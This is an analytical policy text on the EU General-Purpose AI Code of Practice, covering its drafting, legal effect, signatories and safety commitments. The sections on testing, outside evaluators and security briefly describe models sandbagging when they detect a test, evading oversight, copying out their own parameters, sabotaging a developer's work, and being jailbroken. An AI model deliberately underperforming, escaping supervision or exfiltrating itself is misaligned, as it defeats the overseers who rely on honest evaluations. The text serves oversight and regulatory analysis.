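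The AI Office also chose the chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the text, from independent experts who had put themselves forward. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts their number at 13. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists three chairs, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake (a former member of the European Parliament) and Matthias Samwald, and six vice-chairs. Bengio has since joined the scientific panel, so he now advises the office that enforces the duties his chapter covers.

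Participants could comment in meetings or in writing, usually within two weeks. The AI Office also invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs for each drafting round. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, and the fourth was planned for late March 2025. The chairs and the AI Office briefed the AI Board and Parliament, but neither body could vote on the wording.

### Four versions in eight months

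| Version | Published | Main change on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | An outline, with much of the detail still missing |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Refined and expanded commitments |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 16 commitments; performance indicators dropped; discrimination made optional |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | 10 commitments; less detail on risk frameworks |

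The chairs admitted in the *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they had not had time to work out the details, and gave participants until 28 November to respond. Three weeks after that deadline, they published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which was longer and more specific.

The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but came out about three weeks late. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, reports that the chairs wanted to reflect feedback and make the text legally robust, and that some industry executives had criticised the earlier drafts. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs turned to simplifying the Code. They removed the key performance indicators, which Article 56 calls for only "as appropriate". They also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of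 risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess to an optional list.

Industry groups had argued throughout that the Code should add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements. Civil society groups wanted stronger measures, such as mandatory outside assessments of models. The chairs included outside assessment in the third draft and kept it in the final text, with exceptions.

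The final text has twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, and ten of them are about systemic risk. The drop from 16 to ten overstates the change, because the chairs merged several commitments, including those on documentation and public transparency. But they also cut substance, and Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the final Code has less detail on what providers should include in their frameworks for assessing systemic risk and relies more on general principles.

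By then the chairs had missed the legal deadline of 2 May by more than two months, and only 23 days remained before the duties began to apply. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes the political difficulty the chairs faced in adding detail to a law from the Commission's previous term while the new Commission was promising to simplify EU rules and several industries were calling for a pause. The Commission refused to move the Act's deadlines.

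### What signing does in law

Until a harmonised standard exists, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not rely on the Code must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

The Code does not create a presumption of conformity, because the Act attaches one only to harmonised standards. The European Union confirmed this in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, which states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The chairs also wrote into the Code that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, a point that Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* lists among its main takeaways. Commentators sometimes get this wrong. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, for example, claims that signatories have a presumption of conformity as soon as the AI Office finds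 the Code adequate.

Suppose a signatory tests its model as the Code describes, and the AI Office later concludes that the tests missed an obvious risk of cyberattacks. The Commission can argue straight away that Article 55 required more, and the company's adherence to the Code is only evidence in its favour. If the company had followed a harmonised standard instead, the Commission would first have to overcome a presumption that the company had complied.

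Following the Code would still be strong evidence of compliance, though. The Commission has found the Code adequate, and it can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. When it sets a fine, it must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The Commission therefore has grounds to advertise "more legal certainty" for signatories than for other providers. Crowell & Moring also has grounds to conclude that the Code does not provide legal certainty, since the Commission or a court could still find a signatory in breach.

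Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an offence. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that signatories may face extra fines for doing so, but every ground for fines it lists is either a breach of the Act or a failure to cooperate with the Commission. A signatory that drops a commitment loses its easiest proof of compliance with the Act and has to find another. Dropping the commitment would also give the AI Office an obvious reason to investigate.

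### The adequacy assessment

The Commission and the AI Board each published an assessment on 1 August 2025, and both found that the Code adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission matched the Code's twelve commitments to the Act's requirements in its opinion, such as the contents of the technical documentation and the reporting of serious incidents.

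On 17 July, the AI Office invited companies to sign the code. It published the first list of signatories on the same day as the assessments, so the first companies had to decide whether to sign before they knew the result. A negative result was unlikely, because the Commission had chosen the people who wrote the text it was assessing and had organised the drafting.

The Board, made up of member-state representatives, was therefore the more independent check, and the Omnibus has weakened it. Under the old Article 56(6), the AI Office and the Board assessed a code together, but now the Commission assesses it alone, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission must still publish the result and keep monitoring whether the Code achieves its objectives.

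### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's official page about the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 28 in April 2026. By 1 August 2026 the Commission had removed eight names, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and added one, AI Studio Delta, leaving 21. The list was the same in September. The Commission gave no explanation on the page. The eight removed were all little-known organisations, and some may never have provided a general-purpose model.

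None of the large developers left, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Article 56(7) expressly provides for partial adherence only in the opposite case, where a provider of a model without systemic risk limits itself to the duties in Article 53. xAI could sign one chapter alone because the chairs had divided the final Code into three separate chapters, a structure close to what *The AI Act's GPAI Code* had proposed a few months earlier.

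Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The refusal matters more since 12 October 2026, when Meta released Muse Wonder, a model it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, though it published no benchmarks. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, it almost certainly has systemic risk in the Act's sense, and the open-source exemption does not apply. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, writes that Meta's duties in the EU depend on whether it publishes the model's weights, but that would be true only of a model without systemic risk.

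No Chinese developer has signed the Code either, although several have trained models above the compute threshold. The Code covers most leading American developers and the main European one, and the AI Office has to examine the others' methods case by case.

Signatories also help decide how the Code works in practice. Their task force, which the AI Office chairs, first met on 30 January 2026. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the task force coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research.

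### The power to approve a code

Until July 2026, the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union". The Act did not define this phrase, and *The AI Act's GPAI Code* sets out two readings. Under the broad reading, approval would have made the Code binding on every provider, much as the German government can extend a collective wage agreement to employers that did not sign it. Under the narrow reading, which comes from EU data protection law, approval would only have confirmed that the Code was valid in all member states.

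The article prefers the broad reading. The narrow reading makes sense in data protection, where national authorities enforce the law and might disagree about a code, but the Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models. But the broad reading also has a serious problem, because under Articles 53 and 55 providers "may" rely on a code, and an implementing act cannot turn that option into a duty.

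Parliament and Council deleted the power in the Omnibus. Their stated reason, in recital 41, is that the Commission should harmonise conditions by implementing act only where this is strictly necessary. Since codes have limited legal effect, approval did not meet that test. (The recital then says that providers may rely on codes under Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives. It evidently means Article 55(2).)

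This reasoning works if general validity had the narrow meaning, but it is circular under the broad one, since codes had limited effect partly because the Commission had never approved any. Under either meaning, companies such as Meta no longer need to worry that the Commission will extend the Code to them. Member states also lost the committee vote they would have had on an approval.

### Common rules, and the code on labelling

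The Omnibus left in place the Commission's power under Article 56(9) to adopt binding common rules if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. The Act sets no obvious time limit for such a finding. If models changed so much that the Code no longer covered the main risks, the AI Office could probably withdraw its positive assessment, and the Commission could then propose common rules to the member states' committee.

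The Commission has good reasons to avoid this. It would have to declare its flagship project a failure, and signatories would lose the text they had based their compliance on, because recital 41 only supports reliance on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate. Revising the Code would be much easier. The power is more useful as a threat, for example if the large signatories refused to accept a necessary revision.

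Article 50(7) sets up a similar arrangement for codes on marking and labelling AI-generated content. There too, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code and kept its power to adopt common rules if a code proves inadequate. The Commission must assess whether a code for models "covers" the obligations, while for a labelling code it must assess whether adherence is "adequate to ensure compliance". The labelling test sounds stricter, because a code can address a duty without ensuring that companies following the code fulfil it.

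The labelling code has many more signatories, about 190 by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The numbers are hard to compare because the labelling code is also open to organisations that only use generative AI. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reported that Meta accepted the labelling code. Meta evidently objects to the general-purpose AI Code in particular, since it is willing to sign others under the same Act.

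### Waiting for a standard

*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool for companies to use while external bodies develop the technical standards. Marcelin and Apraxine expected standards to supplement the Code "in a few years", but by October 2026 the Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models. In the Omnibus, Parliament and Council told the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay" only for high-risk systems.

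The standards for high-risk systems suggest how long a standard for general-purpose models could take. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in 2023, and they were so late that Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. If the Commission requested a standard for models early in 2027, finishing it before 2029 would be quick by comparison. The Code will probably remain the main guide to Article 55 for years.

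Providers might still prefer a standard, because following one would give them a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* questions whether standard-setting could keep up with the technology and suggests that a regularly updated code might work better. Article 56(8) allows for both, since it requires the AI Office to encourage revisions of the Code in light of emerging standards.

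### The dispute over legitimacy

When the Commission published the final text, five members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Michael McNamara and Axel Voss, objected to how it was written. Andrews reports their letter in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The members wrote that the Commission had allowed provisions on public transparency to be removed at the last minute and rules on assessing and mitigating risk to be weakened. They complained that Parliament had not been consulted on these changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. In their view, the Code narrowed the Act that Parliament had adopted.

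A broader version of the criticism is that unelected experts, under pressure from lobbyists, made policy choices that belong to the legislature. Carey has a similar worry, that private companies will end up defining systemic risk.

Defenders reply that the drafting was unusually open and that the subject required technical experts. They add that the Code is voluntary and the AI Office can revise it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented industry's involvement as an advantage: "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs."

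The claim of openness is justified for the first three drafts, because the AI Office published each one and about a thousand participants could comment on it. Few EU implementing acts get that much outside scrutiny. The deadlines favoured organisations with full-time policy staff, but small groups also took part.

In the last four months, from 11 March to 10 July 2025, the chairs published nothing, and during that time they reduced the detail on risk frameworks. Providers already had their own workshops. If they also saw the final draft early, as the letter alleges, they had a chance to influence it that rightsholders and civil society groups lacked. The legislature created some of this inequality, because Article 56 gives providers a stronger role than civil society and gives Parliament no role. Parliament had another chance to change that in the Omnibus but did not take it.

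The drafting record only partly supports the charge of lobbying. On systemic risk, most changes after December 2024 went in the direction industry wanted, and Benifei said that providers had "obtained important concessions". But the chairs could also have made those changes because they found their second draft too long and legally vulnerable. Industry did not get everything it asked for. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still called the final Code overly prescriptive and said that its provisions on copyright complaints had got worse. Benifei said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He and McNamara, who co-chair Parliament's working group on the AI Act, publicly welcomed the finished Code even though both had signed the critical letter.

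The argument from technical need is convincing for much of the safety chapter. Parliament could not sensibly have written rules for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and would have had to rewrite them every year. The argument is much weaker for the choice of risks. Whether every provider must assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk depends on what the law is meant to protect, and machine learning experts have no special authority on that. The chairs made a political decision when they moved discrimination to the optional list.

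The Code is voluntary, and the Omnibus made sure that the Commission cannot extend it to companies that refuse to sign, but this does not fully answer the critics either. While there is no standard and no common rules, the Code is the only detailed account of Article 55 that the Commission has endorsed, so the AI Office will naturally compare non-signatories' methods with it.

The promise to review the Code has not yet produced a revision. Article 56 sets no date for one, and in September 2026 the European Commission still offered the text of July 2025. The task force that discusses how to apply the Code consists of signatories and does not include the civil society groups and academics who commented on the drafts. When the AI Office organises a revision, it could address the most justified complaint with fairly little effort by publishing the near-final text to everyone at the same time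 and allowing two weeks for comments.

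## What the Code requires of providers of models with systemic risk

The Code of Practice deals with Article 55 in its Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments, more specific "measures" under each, and four appendices. The European Commission maintains that the Code adds no duties to those in the AI Act. A provider that has not signed is therefore not bound by, for example, the Code's two-day deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents, but the Act still requires it to report them "without undue delay".

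In the official text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the drafters cite Article 55(1) as a whole for the first three commitments and do not link each one to a single duty. The content makes most of the links fairly clear:

| Commitment | What the provider does | Duty in Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Writes down how it assesses and reduces systemic risks | Assess and mitigate risks |
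| 2. Risk identification | Lists the risks and develops scenarios for each | Assess and mitigate risks |
| 3. Risk analysis | Tests the model, estimates the risk and monitors it after release | Evaluate the model; assess risks |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed | Assess and mitigate risks |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Adds safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour | Assess and mitigate risks |
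| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model from theft and unauthorised access | Cybersecurity |
| 7. Model report | Explains its tests, safeguards and decision to the AI Office | Evidence for the duties on evaluation, risk and cybersecurity |
| 8. Responsibilities | Decides who in the company manages the risks | Assess and mitigate risks |
| 9. Serious incidents | Tracks, documents and reports them | Serious incidents |
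| 10. Documentation | Keeps records and publishes summaries | Evidence for all four, and part of the documentation under Article 53 |

### The safety framework

Under Commitment 1, a provider writes a Safety and Security Framework for the whole company. The framework sets out the company's risk levels, the safeguards needed at each, and forecasts of when its models will pass the highest level they have reached. It also sets when during development the company will run quick, often automated tests, such as after a certain amount of training compute. If governments or other outsiders can influence a decision to release a model, the framework must describe how.

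The provider must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text. At least once a year after release, it must check whether the framework is still adequate, review its own compliance, and record any breaches and the reasons for them.

Companies were already writing such documents. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. For a company that already had one, the main changes under the Code are the yearly check and the AI Office's access to the full text.

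### Four risks for everyone, and a search for others

Every signatory has to assess four "specified" risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, defines as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging, for instance by helping people who lack the expertise to build a weapon.
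- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, for example through long conversations with people who don't realise what is happening.

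A provider must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the broad types of risk in the Act's definition, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The provider then considers what could cause each risk in its own model. For this step the Code lists 14 capabilities (such as evading human oversight), ten "propensities", or tendencies (such as discriminatory bias), and 13 circumstances of use (such as the number of users). A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, called these lists "pretty state-of-the-art".

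A risk on the provider's list counts as systemic only if it meets the Act's definition, which requires, among other things, that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider develops scenarios of how the harm might come about for each risk that meets the definition, and always for the four specified risks.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Discrimination and privacy are on the list of examples but are not among the four specified risks. A provider can therefore consider discrimination, conclude that it is not specific to the most advanced models, and assess it no further.

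The digital-rights organisation CDT objects to this approach in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025), because the March 2025 draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional. CDT points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and that recital 110 names harmful bias and discrimination. It also cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones did but were more prejudiced against it. According to the drafters' commentary, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the third draft required providers to define risk tiers only for the risks on the mandatory list.

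The drafters replied in the third draft that other laws address these risks better, naming the AI Act's rules on systems, data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. CDT reviewed these laws and found gaps in each. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules on systems may not apply if a company builds the model into a product that is neither high-risk nor subject to transparency duties.

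CDT is convincing about the gaps, but the drafters have the better legal argument. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and much discrimination by AI does not require advanced capabilities. The dialect research shows that one form of bias can increase with model size, but smaller models had it too. But the Act leaves open how strictly to read "specific", and a provider that wants less work will read it strictly.

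The drafters also addressed some of the critics' objections between March and July. The final text requires providers to search for other risks and to set acceptance criteria for every systemic risk they identify. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed the inclusion of fundamental rights among a wider variety of risks. One objection in a joint civil society letter published by CDT (2025) still applies. Outside evaluators test only for the risks that the provider has identified, so nobody outside the company has to check whether it left any out.

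A different complaint came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its comment on the first draft, *EU AI Act*, argued that the specified risks would take resources away from risks "more grounded in recent evidence". That concern was reasonable in late 2024, but it is much weaker now for loss of control, since actual incidents led the scientific panel to hold a special meeting on that risk in October 2026.

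### Testing the model

Commitment 3 and its appendix specify how providers must evaluate their models, with requirements for the tests, the testers and their working conditions. The results must be valid and reproducible, and must reasonably indicate how the model behaves outside the test. At least some of the testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal behaviour nobody was looking for.

Testers must also try to bring out everything the model can do. They have to match the skill and tools of the people who might misuse it, and guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse because it detects a test. If a criminal group could give the model hacking software and let it run for days, it isn't enough to test the model by asking it questions in a chat window. The evaluation team needs access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business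 days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods.

After testing, the provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express this in numbers or in words, such as "probability: unlikely, impact: high". The provider must also keep monitoring the model after release, for example through user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and analysis of usage data. At the signatories' fourth task force meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could support this monitoring, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

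#### Outside evaluators

In addition to running its own tests, a provider must have qualified outside evaluators assess the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must be independent of the provider in their finances, operations and management. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission.

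A provider does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second is when the provider searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception addresses industry's practical objection that there are few qualified evaluators, but not Ebers's legal objection that Article 55 never mentions outsiders. A company that agrees with him can decline to sign the Code.

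The provider must also give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the model's written-out reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards. It may not take legal action against them for their tests or for publishing the results, as long as they follow rules such as not misusing users' data. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Without these protections, a company could use its terms of service against researchers who embarrass it.

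To count as similarly safe or safer, a model must score no higher than a "safe reference model" on general and risk-specific tests, apart from negligible differences, and must have no new risk scenario or other known reason for concern. The reference model has normally been through the full assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve without one if the provider knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Few new frontier models qualify this way, because they usually outperform anything from early 2025.

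#### What public benchmarks cover

A provider could not meet these requirements by running the best-known public tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how well about 195,000 questions from six benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the Code. Most of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test for social bias. The researchers had a language model label each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests, after checking the model's labels against those of human experts on a sample of about 600 questions.

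More than half of the questions related to whether a model makes things up, and over a quarter concerned bias. Only 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None tested whether a model can evade oversight, copy itself or automate AI research. When the researchers grouped the results by the four specified risks, harmful manipulation appeared to have 88% coverage and each of the others less than 2%. Most of that 88% is questions about errors and bias, as only 642 questions tested manipulation directly.

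The study shows that high scores on popular benchmarks prove very little about systemic risk, but it doesn't show that companies leave these risks untested. Prandi and colleagues looked at benchmarks that companies commonly report and left out confidential work by outside testers. They also left out SecureBio's biology benchmark, although their review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. Their list of 13 capabilities lacks the Code's item on serious infringements of fundamental rights.

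Testing has changed a lot since 2025, at least for cyber offence. The UK AI Security Institute's rapid tests of Anthropic's Mythos model are far closer to what the Code requires than any list of exam questions. Several of the six benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish between leading models. The gap between tests and the Code's requirements is probably still wide for loss of control, because it's hard to build a realistic test of whether a model would escape supervision, and harder still if the model can tell it is being tested.

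### From risk tiers to release: an example

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is planning a model called Larch. It notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027, before training starts, so it must approve its framework by 29 March. For cyber offence, the framework contains these tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do without human help | Safeguards the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find known flaws in a single program | Ordinary terms of use |
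| 2 | Take over a small, poorly defended test network | Filters that block requests for attacks |
| 3 | Take over a well-protected corporate test network | Stronger filters; full cyber abilities only for vetted security firms |
| 4 | Take over an industrial network while defenders respond | No release |

The Code requires the company to define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The company then follows these steps.

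1. It develops a scenario in which five criminals with little technical training rent access to Larch and use it to shut down hospital networks for ransom.
2. In August, its own team and an outside evaluator test a version of Larch without safeguards, using the tools that such a group could obtain. In 20 attempts, Larch never takes over the well-protected network. In its best attempt, it completes eight of the ten stages of the attack.
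3. The company compares this with its tiers. Larch has reached tier 2 but not tier 3.
4. It adds the safety margin that the Code requires. The margin must allow for improvements after the tests, for abilities the testers failed to bring out and for safeguards that might not hold. Under the company's rule, a model counts as having reached a tier once it completes 70% of the stages in any attempt, so the company treats Larch as a tier 3 model.
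5. It checks the tier 3 safeguards. It has not yet set up vetting for security firms, and testers get past the filters in 3 of 50 attempts. The company decides that the risk is not acceptable, so it may not release Larch.
6. It sets up the vetting and improves the filters, then identifies and analyses the risks again. This time testers fail in all 200 attempts to get past the filters. The company decides that the risk is acceptable and sets the release for 4 October.
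7. It gives the AI Office its model report by 4 October. If the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report with its main reasons and deliver the full version by 25 October.

The company would repeat these steps for the other three specified risks and any others it had identified. It must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, since several moderate risks could add up to a serious one.

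### Who decides what is acceptable

The Code sets the order of the steps in this example, but the company chose every number. A competitor could decide that a model reaches tier 3 only when it takes over the network in half of all attempts and release an identical model with weaker safeguards. Carey's concern that private companies will end up defining systemic risk applies most directly here.

The final text gives providers more discretion over risk tiers than the third draft did. CDT had praised the third draft because it required providers to identify an unacceptable tier for each mandatory risk, which amounted to a set of red lines. The final text requires a provider to define a tier that the model has not reached and to justify how it uses its tiers. A provider still cannot proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable, but it can rewrite its tiers if it explains the change in a log and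 sends the new version to the AI Office.

In their statement on the final text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs described difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and said they considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They did not specifically defend the providers' discretion. The best defence of it is that in 2025 there was no agreed measure of acceptable cyber risk, and a figure in the Code could have been out of date within months. A single limit for all providers would also have been a political decision, and critics already thought the experts had made too many of those.

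Much depends on whether the AI Office challenges weak criteria. It can compare the unredacted frameworks of all signatories, so it should notice if one company's tiers are much more lenient than the others'. It could then argue that the company has not properly assessed or mitigated the risk under Article 55, though the Code contains no figure to support this. This work also requires skilled staff, and the chairs wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

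### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attacks, such as "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The Code lists filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access to vetted users first as examples, but does not require any of them. Providers must take the method of release into account, so safeguards that were adequate for paid access to Larch might not be adequate if the company published the model's parameters.

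Commitment 6 covers theft and unauthorised access. The provider sets a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code defines the latter as roughly ten experienced professionals who have several months, a budget of up to €1 million and good existing infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. Insiders include AI models that try to copy out their own parameters or sabotage the company's work.

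The attackers that the Code names as a minimum do not include foreign intelligence services. A provider must also consider other attackers it expects, given what its models can do, and a company with a frontier model could hardly claim that no government is interested in it. Even so, the minimum is modest for a model that states would want to steal.

An appendix lists the protections. The provider keeps a register of every copy of the parameters, encrypts them, limits who can access them, checks the backgrounds of staff with access, runs models in isolated environments and hires people to attack its defences. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

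A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But the Code does not specify whether to compare the models' capabilities overall or for each risk. A provider whose model is worse than the best downloadable model at most tasks but better at hacking could claim an exemption that would defeat the purpose of the rule.

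### Incident deadlines

Commitment 9 sets the reporting deadlines that Article 55 leaves out, according to the type of harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters or a model copying them out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
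| Serious harm to health, breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The limits of two, ten and fifteen days match those in Article 73 of the Act, which the legislature set in 2024 for high-risk AI systems. The five-day limit applies to the category missing from the Act's definition of a serious incident.

The reporting period starts when the provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Suppose criminals use Larch to destroy a water company's control system on 3 November, and the police inform the provider on 10 November. The provider must report by 12 November, even if it can't yet prove that Larch was involved. The first report covers the chain of events, who was harmed and how the provider responded. The root cause analysis can come later. The provider must send an update at least every four weeks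 until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Providers might try to avoid these deadlines by not looking for incidents. The Code therefore requires them to review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. Providers must keep the records for at least five years. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Providers do not have to report near misses separately, but an incident report must include any connected pattern of near misses they have detected.

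### The model report and other records

Commitment 7 requires a provider to submit a report on each model before release, which Article 55 does not. This requirement is probably the Code's most useful contribution to supervision, because the AI Office gets the evidence without having to ask for it.

In the model report, the provider must justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail. For Larch, one such condition might be a new hacking tool that lets the model complete the last two stages of the attack. The report also includes the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, the outside evaluators' reports if available, and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The random samples are a good safeguard because they let officials see what the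 model did and not only the company's summary. The provider may redact only what national security law requires.

The provider must update the report when something undermines its justification. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, so Larch's would be due by 4 April 2028. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if the provider will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk.

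Commitment 10 requires the provider to keep a detailed description of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. The provider must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CDT objected to similar wording in the third draft because it made secrecy the default, whereas the second draft had encouraged publication. Researchers and journalists may therefore be unable to compare companies' risk tiers, although the AI Office can.

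### Four responsibilities and the October 2026 report

Commitment 8 is about who manages the risks inside the company. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company manages systemic risk. A committee of the board could do this.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks and the response to incidents. It belongs to executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research.
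- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking their work. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, does this and must not also run research or products.
- **Assurance** means telling the board whether the arrangements work. The head of internal audit could do this, with outside help where appropriate.

If Larch's head of research wanted to release the model in August despite the test results, the chief risk officer, who has no product of their own to protect, could object. The auditors would check that the board learned of the disagreement. The Code presumes that a provider fulfils Measure 8.1 if it assigns responsibilities this way. Small companies can use simpler arrangements.

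Measure 8.2 requires providers to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture" and lists signs of one, such as that staff feel able to raise concerns and that providers don't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

These rules are fairly detailed, but companies still needed help with them. On 28 October 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code, the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report interprets Commitment 8, concentrating on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets that measure by its wording, context and purpose, much as a court would interpret a law. It also compares the measures with good practice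 in other safety-critical industries. From this, it sets out what providers should do first under all three measures and gives a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

The report does not amend the Code, and a provider can organise itself differently. But signatories have accepted that the chapter must be interpreted in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. It is debatable whether a research report on the Code counts as such guidance. In practice, a company that ignores the checklist will probably have to explain why.

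The need for such a report supports the broader criticism that the Code gives companies too little guidance on turning its requirements into working risk management. Paul Weiss had already made a similar point about the final text. The safety margin, for example, must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This definition doesn't help a company choose between a 70% margin and a 90% one. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Both views are reasonable, because the Code is specific about procedures and deadlines but vague about how much safety is enough.

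The signatories' task force is working out the details of other parts of the Code. At its third meeting, members discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation and how to forecast when models will reach higher risk tiers, possibly by combining several companies' estimates into an industry-wide one, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A shared forecast could make it harder for a company to claim that it had not foreseen a dangerous capability.

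The chairs wanted the AI Office to give ongoing guidance, review the Code regularly, for example every two years, and have a way to make emergency updates in exceptional cases. The European Commission has promised a review at least every two years, so the first is due by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. The chairs had also written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, and asked the Commission to keep the systemic-risk class that small.

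## The 2026 regulation on model evaluations and fines

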